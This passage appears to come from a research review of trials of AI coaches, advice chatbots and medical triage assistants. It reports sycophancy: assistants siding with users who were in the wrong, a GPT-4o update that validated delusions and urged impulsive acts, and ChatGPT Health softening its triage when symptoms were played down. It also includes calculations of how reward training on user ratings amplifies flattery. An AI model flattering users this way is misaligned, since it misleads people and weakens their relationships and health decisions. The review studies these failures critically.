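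Terblanche and colleagues attribute Vici's success to consistency. Vici asked about progress every time, made users write down their goals and kept a record, whereas a human coach may forget to ask about last month's plan or spend the session on a more interesting topic. These tasks require little interpersonal skill and no RLHF. Their explanation suggests that a coach helps a student who wants a 75% average partly by regularly asking about that goal.

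The comparison between Vici and the coaches is weaker than it looks in the table, because students were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The two trials took place two years apart, and the second extended into the first months of the pandemic. The analysis also included only students who completed all eight surveys, which was 94 of the 105 assigned to a coach but only 75 of the 134 assigned to Vici. If students who did not benefit from Vici tended to stop answering, the results would overstate its benefit.

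De Haan and colleagues persuaded every manager to fill in the later questionnaires, so their results included people who had ignored the chatbot. This alone could account for some of the difference between the two results. The managers also had one month, compared with six in the Vici trial. Students in the Vici trial had no reason to think that other participants were getting a human coach.

### When clients only think the coach is a machine

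It is hard to separate people's disappointment at getting a machine from the machine's actual failings. Barger (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, did so by having human coaches play the AI. Clients had a single one-hour session about a personal goal, either with a human coach or with a talking animated figure they believed was an AI. The same five professional coaches conducted both kinds of session, and they didn't know when they were playing the AI.

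Barger expected clients to form a stronger working alliance with the human coach, but both groups reported moderately high alliances, with no significant difference. So if the coaching is equally skilled, believing that it comes from a machine may not weaken the alliance much, at least over an hour. In Ruben and colleagues' labelling experiment, people did rate replies lower when they thought a chatbot had written them, but they read only one short text, while Barger's clients had an expert's full attention.

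This makes it more likely that the weak alliance in the managers' trial came from what the chatbot wrote, or from typing on WhatsApp, than from the managers knowing it was a chatbot. De Haan and colleagues go further, citing Barger's work as a sign that missing out on a human coach doesn't reduce the benefit of coaching. But *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* covers how clients felt about one session and leaves their progress towards the goal to a separate study. Its clients also had much less reason to be disappointed, since they all got expert coaching.

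### A career coach built on Claude

A general assistant can hold a much freer conversation than either of those chatbots. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested a career coach called Leon, which was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with instructions for the role. They recruited 517 employed adults online, mostly in the UK and the US, and asked them to set three goals for the coming month.

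One group typed in their goals with no help. A second first had to spend at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their career, what energised them, their priorities and the constraints they expected. The third discussed similar topics with Leon for an average of 22 minutes. The written questions help show how much of the benefit comes from thinking about one's goals in a structured way, without a conversation.

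Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.02 with no support, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with Leon.

| Comparison | Difference in progress (d) | Difference in feeling accountable (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Leon and no support | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Questionnaire and no support | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Leon and questionnaire | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.43 |

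Leon helped more than no intervention, but the trial didn't show that it helped more than a list of questions. The trial also can't rule out a modest advantage over the list, since the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.35.

Participants liked Leon much more than the questionnaire at first. Asked right after the session how likely they were to recommend it, they rated Leon 0.52 standard deviations higher. Two weeks later, the difference was no longer significant. A developer choosing between the two on first impressions would pick Leon, though users made about as much progress toward their goals with the questionnaire.

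Schimpf and colleagues think that Leon's particular contribution was social accountability, the feeling of having to answer to someone for one's progress. Leon raised this feeling by 0.51 points over the questionnaire on a seven-point scale. Among people in those two groups, each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 more points of progress. Multiplying the two gives the estimated indirect effect:

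0.51 × 0.29 ≈ 0.15 points of progress

That is roughly all of the small difference between the two groups. The first number comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done, regardless of who asks the questions. The same calculation did not explain Leon's advantage over no support, which was the only significant difference in progress. Accountability is a plausible explanation, and it fits Vici's success, but this trial doesn't establish it.

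The main analysis includes only 323 of the 517 participants, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the first session, 53 people left the questionnaire group because of the 20-minute minimum. Those who stayed may have been unusually diligent, which would make the questionnaire look better. About 40% of the goals people set with Leon were unrelated to their careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group, because Leon was instructed to follow the user's own priorities. Leon's users also wrote much more specific goals, but specificity didn't reliably predict progress once the researchers controlled for accountability. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

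No one in this trial saw a human coach. Schimpf and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.59 across randomised trials of human coaching, larger than Leon's 0.33, but most of the clients in those trials had several sessions, while Leon's had one.

### An exercise coach that asks before advising

Researchers at Stanford built an exercise app with a language-model coach, Beebo, designed to avoid giving orders. The app, described in *Bloom* (2025), draws on Active Choices, an established counselling programme. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), the team at first simply told a language model to conduct the opening interview, but it went off topic, gave unsolicited advice and made assumptions about what the user wanted.

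One would expect this behavior from a model whose training had rewarded single replies that look helpful, although the team didn't investigate the cause. They addressed the problem with several prompts instead of retraining. One set of prompts kept the conversation on each topic until Beebo had covered it. Another made the system choose one of 11 strategies, such as asking an open question or reflecting back what the user had said, before writing the reply.

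In a four-week study, 54 people used either Bloom with Beebo or a version without a language model. Both versions had planning tools, reminders and a garden on the home screen that grew as the user exercised. The two groups increased their physical activity by about the same amount. Beebo's users became more satisfied with how active they were and more convinced that the activity was doing them good, and some realised that gardening counted as physical activity.

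That change of attitude may keep people moving after the study ends, as the team hopes, or it may only make them content with the exercise they already get. The study's four weeks were too short to tell which. With about 27 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, so it also can't show that Beebo has no effect on how much people exercise. The app without Beebo was deliberately designed to be a strong comparison.

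### The trial that is still missing

None of these trials compares a current frontier assistant with skilled coaches for equal time and with long follow-up of clients, and there may be no completed trial that does. The managers' trial had suitable coaches, but its chatbot was old-fashioned and hardly used. The trial by Schimpf and colleagues had a capable assistant but no coaches. The student trials lasted long enough, but they used a scripted chatbot and did not randomly assign students to either the chatbot or a person.

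A trial planned by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, may fill part of the gap. In *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026) registered a plan to assign about 200 employees of a financial services firm to certified coaches or to a coaching platform's generative AI tool. They will measure confidence and other attitudes to leadership. Supervisors will also rate job performance before and after the coaching, and these ratings don't depend on how much the employees enjoyed it. The researchers don't predict which group will do better. The trial has no results yet, as the coaching is due to run until March 2027 and the trial until July.

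Even that trial may not settle the question. It can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4, roughly the coaches' lead in the managers' trial, but could miss a smaller one. It has no group without coaching, so a tie could mean that both kinds of coaching worked or that neither did. The plan also doesn't fix how much time clients spend with the AI, so if they use it little, it would again be hard to tell whether a poor result came from low use or low skill.

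### Following an assistant's advice

Most people who ask an assistant about their job or marriage don't sign up for coaching; they have one conversation and then decide what to do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do after such a conversation. The study was done for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In it, 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

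Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for advice reported following it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had presumably received a few suggestions about their hobbies. Because people evidently try much of what a chatbot proposes, the difference of 16 percentage points is more useful than the 75.6% alone. People followed advice on serious matters too, including 62% of those who described their problem as very severe.

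Wellbeing fell briefly after the advice conversations, and by the follow-up it did not differ between people who had received advice and those who had chatted about hobbies. The researchers concluded that following the advice brought no more benefit than casual conversation.

The advice may still have been useful. A general wellbeing questionnaire is a crude measure of whether a conversation about back pain or a pay rise helped, because someone can solve either problem without their overall mood changing within three weeks. Both groups also talked to GPT-4o, so comparing them can't establish whether the conversation itself helped, or whether a friend or careers adviser would have done better.

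Dangerous advice is unlikely to explain the result. Luettgau and colleagues built a filter, with help from doctors, career coaches and relationship counsellors, that caught harmful replies before anyone saw them. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one.

Some versions of GPT-4o had access to the participant's details and questionnaire answers, the kind of information a human adviser learns by asking. People followed advice from these versions slightly more often than advice given without that information (77.7% against 73.6%), and later reported higher wellbeing. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, points out that people don't follow all advice, and cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But in a personal quarrel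 the reasons usually sound good, because the assistant has only one side's account.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments have studied replies much like the one that took the user's side in the quarrel at Mum's birthday. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 assistants endorsed what a user had done. Across several sets of questions, the assistants did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the assistants sided with the poster 51% of the time.

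A forum's verdict on a family dispute can be wrong, and newer models have since been released. The researchers also tested how such replies affect the people who read them. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In a third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a live assistant. The researchers set up one version of the assistant to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial products do, and another to do so less often.

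| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic replies | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Repair here meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smallest for people's real conflicts, where they could draw on their own memories, but even then it appeared after a single conversation.

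People preferred the assistant that had this effect on them. The 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, covers the first and third experiments and reports that participants in both rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also trusted that assistant more and were more willing to bring it a similar problem again.

The harm came from the endorsement itself. It didn't seem to matter whether the reply had a warm, human tone or a neutral one, or whether people thought a person or an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why its users were less inclined to make up with that person.

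The live experiment had no control group that went without a conversation, so its result could mean that flattery made people less willing to repair the relationship, that the more critical assistant made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised. The disputes in the live experiment were fairly minor, but repair isn't always the right aim. Someone whose sister has been stealing from their mother, for example, may be right to stay angry. Even so, an adviser who makes people surer of themselves without having heard the other side isn't doing the job well.

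### If the user's rating becomes the reward

The blind-rating studies couldn't show whether the advice that judges preferred left people better off. In these experiments, the version that people rated higher made them less willing to mend a relationship. Training on such ratings teaches an assistant to produce more of that version.

The difference in rated quality was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale for the real conflicts. The preprint's figures imply that a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would rate its replies higher than a randomly chosen user of the other assistant would rate theirs about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on comparisons this uneven would score the sycophantic reply about 0.37 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the starting model wrote each kind of reply half the time, the best possible model under the KL penalty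 would write the sycophantic one about two thirds of the time with β at 0.5 and about 97% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training stops short of this, and developers now try to counteract sycophancy.

Developers could reduce the effect by using uninvolved raters or a rubric, but they would have to choose to give users something other than the responses users rate highest. That would be a difficult commercial decision if the flattering responses also bring users back.

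Immediate mood would be no better as a reward. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, talking about a problem lowered people's wellbeing for a while, and talking about hobbies didn't. An assistant trained to make people feel good by the end of the conversation might therefore learn to steer them away from their problems.

Asking people later how they are doing is practical, at least with paid participants, since about 95% of those in that trial came back after two to three weeks. But their general wellbeing hardly depended on whether they had received advice, so a reward based on it would provide very little training signal. A more specific question would be more informative, such as whether a user who asked for advice about their sister has spoken to her since. The developer would still have to decide whether a yes always indicates a good outcome.

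## Trials of medical and mental health conversations

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out whether chat assistants help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people took part online. They read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. They then said what the illness might be and what to do about it, for example see a GP or go to A&E. One group consulted a language model, while the control group used other means, such as an online search or their own judgement.

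The laypeople who had a language model made no better decisions on average than those who didn't, although the models did very well on standard tests of medical knowledge. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, concluded that AI isn't ready to take on the role of the physician. That may well be right, but the trial didn't compare the models with physicians.

### Where the conversations broke down

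Participants often didn't know which details to give the model. Someone given the headache scenario might type that their head is killing them after a night out and ask what to take, without mentioning that the pain came on within seconds. A doctor would ask how quickly the pain started, because a sudden severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain. An assistant that answers without asking may recommend water and painkillers. Training that rewards one reply at a time could encourage this, but the trial didn't examine how developers had trained the models.

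Slight differences in wording also produced very different answers, and the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. This matters for RLHF because ratings from people who can't identify good advice are a poor measure of a reply's medical content.

EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that tests with simulated patients had not predicted how badly real people would do. A language model playing a patient has the whole case in its instructions and may give the important facts more readily than a person would. The emotional support methods that train on simulated users could have the same weakness.

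The participants only imagined being ill. A real patient knows how the pain feels and has more reason to keep asking, but may also be too frightened to think clearly, so it isn't obvious which way this biased the result. The models are also older now. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives GPT-4o, from 2024, as its example of a model with near-perfect scores on medical knowledge tests. A newer model may be less sensitive to wording, but it still can't take the sudden onset into account unless the user mentions it, either unprompted or in reply to a question.

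### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, Google's medical system, leads the questioning. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients who had booked an urgent care appointment at a primary care clinic. Each patient had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and ended with possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers sent the doctor the transcript and a summary.

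A physician watched every chat through a shared screen. The supervisors had instructions to stop a chat if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the conversation badly upset the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They never stopped a chat, but they spoke to the patient three times, once to check further symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as a future one.

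The patients were at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, so AMIE never had to send anyone to hospital. The researchers also excluded two chats because the patient wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on the booking, in one case a mental health problem. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger on average than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

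Eight weeks after the visits, three doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish a final diagnosis. Of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments, AMIE had listed the right diagnosis first for 55 (56%), among its top three for 73 (75%) and among its top seven for 88 (90%).

The 90% figure may be inflated because the doctors who saw the patients had been sent AMIE's list beforehand, and in 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test. A doctor who reads "probably a viral infection" and finds nothing to contradict it may write that down, and AMIE's suggestion is then counted as correct. The 46 cases confirmed by a test are more convincing, and accuracy there was also high, though somewhat lower than in the rest.

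### Similar plans, but doctors were more practical

Evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those in the doctors' notes, without being told which were which. The researchers had cut the lists of diagnoses to equal length and put the plans into the same format. This seems to have hidden the source, which the evaluators identified correctly in only 59% of cases. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

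The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient and read the medical record, which AMIE could not do, and most had seen AMIE's notes. AMIE's costlier plans may partly reflect this missing information, since someone who can't listen to a chest has good reason to suggest an X-ray. On the other hand, the comparison group included nurse practitioners and doctors still in training, along with fully qualified physicians. A result of "no significant difference" in 98 cases is also consistent with a moderate difference in either direction.

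No nurse or doctor took the same history by chat for comparison, so the study can't show whether AMIE was better at talking to patients than a person would have been. Most patients rated it favourably, and in interviews many called it empathetic and said it was less intimidating than a clinic. But fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of concerns higher than the patients did. The patients' ratings were also lower than those actors had given in earlier AMIE studies, which Brodeur and colleagues suggest may reflect a basic limit of testing with actors.

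Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 75% of their survey responses, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the appointment. Some compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They also said patients arrived better organised, which left more of the visit for counselling. These are impressions from people who knew they were in a study. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that without a controlled comparison the study can't quantify AMIE's benefit over the usual workflow.

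### A general model with instructions

This version of AMIE was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general Google model with no medical fine-tuning, given instructions that took it through five phases of a consultation. Before each reply, it updated a private summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of what it still needed to find out. The researchers refined the instructions using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients. After 50 patients, they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality.

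AMIE's manner therefore came from Google's general training and the researchers' instructions. Google evidently got a conversation that physicians rated highly without needing to collect doctors' preferences between medical replies. This fits the simulated comparison by Liévin and colleagues, in which a newer general model did better than an older one with AMIE's special training.

The study doesn't show how much of this is due to RLHF, because it didn't test the same instructions on a model without the preference step. The instructions also contributed a good deal, since they made the system keep track of missing information and ask about it before offering an assessment. The assistants in the Oxford trial needed to do this too, and apparently didn't do it well enough. Stanford's exercise coach needed similar prompting before it stopped giving unsolicited advice. General post-training may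 produce a model that is pleasant and knowledgeable in conversation but still needs instructions to take a history.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may also make chat assistants tend to please users. The supervising physicians mentioned over-validating health anxiety as a hypothetical risk. For example, a patient who is sure that a mole is cancer may become even surer after a very sympathetic chat.

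In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a randomised trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Subject to ethics approval, the trial will recruit consenting patients across the country and compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice in virtual care. The trial could provide the control group that the Boston study lacked. The announcement doesn't specify the number of patients or the outcomes to be compared.

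### Triage by ChatGPT Health

Most people who consult an assistant do so without a physician supervising. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, in January 2026. In an independent test that month, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked it how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. The cases were two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. The researchers sent 16 variants of each case, changing the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

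Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more. The table covers the half of the cases that each have a single correct answer.

| Correct recommendation | Replies | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
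| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of 128 replies about strokes, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it never under-triaged the patient. Across both sets, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 replies, or 17%. Neither percentage shows how often it would under-triage emergencies in ordinary use, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

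The asthma replies are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses from a rescue inhaler, and test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and called the situation unstable or in need of prompt treatment, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) points out that its explanations often identified the danger even when its advice was reassuring. A layperson would have trouble spotting the mistake because the reply mentions the warning signs and sounds balanced.

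Over-triage was much more common and had a clearer pattern. ChatGPT Health told 95% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor when it had no test results, but did so in 34% of replies when it had them. Caution is reasonable when less is known, and an unnecessary appointment is usually a smaller mistake than a missed emergency. But minor complaints are far more common than emergencies, so a service that did this at scale could send many people to doctors unnecessarily.

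In cases where either of two adjacent levels was acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of replies when a remark played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when there was no such remark. This resembles the sycophancy in earlier experiments, although here the assistant may have been giving in to somebody else's opinion rather than the patient's. The patient's race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out an effect.

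### Was the test unfair?

OpenAI objected to the method, and its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study misrepresents how health conversations in ChatGPT typically go. In a reply reported by Medical Economics, the company added that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

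The prompts restricted ChatGPT Health to the information in the message and told it to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these restrictions mattered. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

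The first study used 17 cases that language models had written under a physician's direction. In one case, about an asthma attack, three of the five models tested chose emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to answer by choosing a letter. All three recommended it every time when they answered in their own words. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

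The second study used the 60 original cases and six models. A language model rewrote each case the way a patient might put it, keeping every fact, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Wording and form of answer | Recommendations in the acceptable range | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
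| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The models scored worse with free answers this time, but every free answer counted as under-triage had advised care the same day. The scoring offered only "within 24–48 hours" or "emergency department now", and the AI judges chose the first. Telling someone with worsening asthma to be seen today is much safer than telling them to wait two days, even if it falls short of the guideline. In 60% of free answers, the urgency also depended on something the patient should check, such as a reading at home, and a test with only one message can't show what the patient would have found.

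The correct answers were also open to dispute. A physician who didn't know the AI judges' scores reviewed a small set of replies, chosen to include difficult ones. For 15 disputed replies, the physician's choice of urgency fell within the official range only six times. The physician considered 20 of 23 sampled replies clinically safe.

So the 51.6% isn't a general failure rate for chat assistants. But a normal conversation might not fix the problem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested single messages too, and their results differed between the two sets of cases. In the Oxford trial, ordinary people could talk with the models and still made no better decisions than the control group. OpenAI is right that follow-up questions could help, but testing this requires real users to answer them. The underlying model in Ramaswamy and colleagues' log is also a version of GPT-5 mini, so their results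 may not apply to OpenAI's larger or later models.

The title of Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, suggests that OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, did better in a similar test. Doctors know which facts matter and can overrule the tool's recommendation, so the result doesn't carry over to members of the public using a chatbot at home.

### Alerts about suicide

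ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with seven scenarios, each in 16 variants, and ran every variant with and without medical test results. The crisis line alert appeared in 41 of 224 replies.

The alert was also erratic. For a person who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included test results and vital signs, even though blood results do not make such a person safer. The alert never appeared in 32 replies to a sleep-deprived new parent with a method in mind.

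The alert appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) for the three scenarios with an identified method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) for the four without one. Most of those 25 came from a single scenario. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, called the alerts inverted, meaning that they appeared more reliably at lower risk than at higher, but the published counts show inconsistency more clearly than inversion. Seven scenarios are too few to say much about how the alert depends on risk. Even so, its failure to appear for someone with a method is a serious fault.

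The written advice was better than the alert. In 64 replies to psychiatric cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency only once. A user who read the reply would usually have learned that they needed to see someone soon, but written cases can't show whether they would have acted on it without a number to call.

### Psychiatric interviews with simulated patients

The AMIE clinic study avoided mental health conversations because nobody had validated the system for psychiatric problems. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models, eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric encounters. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, and the experts scored 37 points higher than the model.

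| Subjective rating | Experts | Best language models |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interviewing | 4.25 | 3.72 |
| Expressed empathy | 1.22 | 2.16 |
| Rigour of diagnosis | 2.54 | 3.14 |
| Appropriate treatment | 2.96 | 3.48 |
| Quality of clinical notes | 4.01 | 3.89 |

The experts were better at getting the information they needed, while the models expressed more sympathy. This differs from the first AMIE study, where the doctors and AMIE gathered information about equally well. Psychiatric interviews may depend more on knowing what to ask next when the patient is evasive or confused.

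I am wary of judging psychiatrists by the empathy scores, since a clinician has little reason to console a simulated patient.

### Therapy chatbots and waiting lists

Therabot is probably the best-known therapy chatbot built on a language model. In a 2025 randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, its users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Its developers had fine-tuned it on therapy dialogues written by experts, so the trial tested how well a model can learn from good examples. It did not measure what training on human preferences between replies would add. Brodeur and colleagues note that staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and contacted patients if a response was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern.

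Outperforming a waiting list is meaningful because the comparison accounts for improvement that would have happened anyway. People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, and many would improve without treatment. Suppose that people start with an average depression score of 18, and that after a month those on the waiting list average 15 and those with a chatbot average 11. The chatbot group has improved by seven points, but it would have improved by three without the chatbot, so the estimated benefit is four points.

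Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list doesn't show which part of the programme helped. People with a chatbot also get attention, a reason to reflect on their week and the hope that something will work, while people on a waiting list may put off other efforts until their turn comes. For example, people who used the career coach Leon did better than people who had no support, but their advantage over people given a list of written questions was small and could have been due to chance.

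Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list also doesn't show how well a therapist would have done. In the invented example, a therapist's clients might have averaged 8 or 13. The effect of therapy in another trial can't answer this, since its patients may have been more ill, had more sessions or faced a less discouraging wait. To find out, the researchers would have to assign people from the same group to either the chatbot or a therapist.

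Showing that a chatbot is about as good as a therapist takes a much larger trial than showing that it is better than a waiting list. Under the usual statistical standards, each group needs roughly 15.7 / d² people, where d is the effect size the trial has to detect. Detecting a chatbot's advantage of 0.6 over a waiting list takes about 44 people per group. Showing that a chatbot is no more than 0.2 worse than a therapist, assuming they are in fact equal, takes about 390 per group, and the trial would need enough therapist time to treat several hundred people. Using skilled therapists and full sessions would make the test stronger but also more expensive.

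### Safety, decisions and health outcomes

The safety evidence is best for supervised use. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, which is encouraging, but there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if each chat had an independent 3% chance of needing to be stopped. That risk could be acceptable in a clinic with a physician watching, but not in an unsupervised service used by millions, including people with the emergencies, pregnancies and mental health crises that the Boston study excluded. The triage tests, which cover some of these cases, found dangerous advice on asthma and unreliable suicide alerts, but they didn't measure how often real users come to harm.

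The Oxford trial is the most direct evidence about decisions because it measured what people chose to do after using an assistant. It found no advantage over what they would otherwise have done. The AMIE study suggests that an assistant that leads the questioning can help a doctor prepare, but it had no control group. Brodeur and colleagues cite other work in which consultations became more efficient when patients gave a language model their history before seeing a specialist. These findings concern improvements to visits in which a doctor still makes the decision.

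Therabot's trial measured symptoms, while the medical studies didn't measure whether patients' health improved. The Oxford participants weren't ill, and the patients in the ChatGPT Health study were invented. The Boston researchers followed real patients' records for eight weeks, but mainly to check the diagnosis. Every patient in that study talked to AMIE, so the researchers couldn't have compared recovery with and without it.

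A randomised trial in ordinary care could measure an assistant's effect on patient outcomes if it were large enough. Suppose that 2% of patients have an avoidable hospital admission under standard care and that a good assistant would halve this. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 2,300 patients in each group, and researchers would have to follow them up to find out who had been admitted.

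## Observation of assistants in public use

Some harms from chat assistants are too rare for a trial of typical size to detect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that each week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 1,000 participants would include one or two such people, and a trial that excluded mental health complaints, as the Boston clinic study did, might include none.

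Trials also end after weeks or months, while some people talk to an assistant every day for much longer. Researchers choose who takes part, and they are unlikely to recruit someone who believes that planes over the house are stealing their thoughts, but such a person can open ChatGPT at any hour. Evidence about these users comes from chat logs, surveys, complaints and the companies' own reports. It covers far more people than any trial, but it is much weaker for establishing cause and effect.

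### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, describes the training and testing in more detail.

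Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

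Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the starting model writes a frank reply and a flattering reply equally often, and the frank one scores 0.7 points higher. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal model would write the flattering reply about once in 1,100 times. Suppose two changes each shift the difference in scores by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering reply. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.3 and the flattering one appears about 5% of the time. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and appears 73% of the time.

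The GPT-4o update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

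By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

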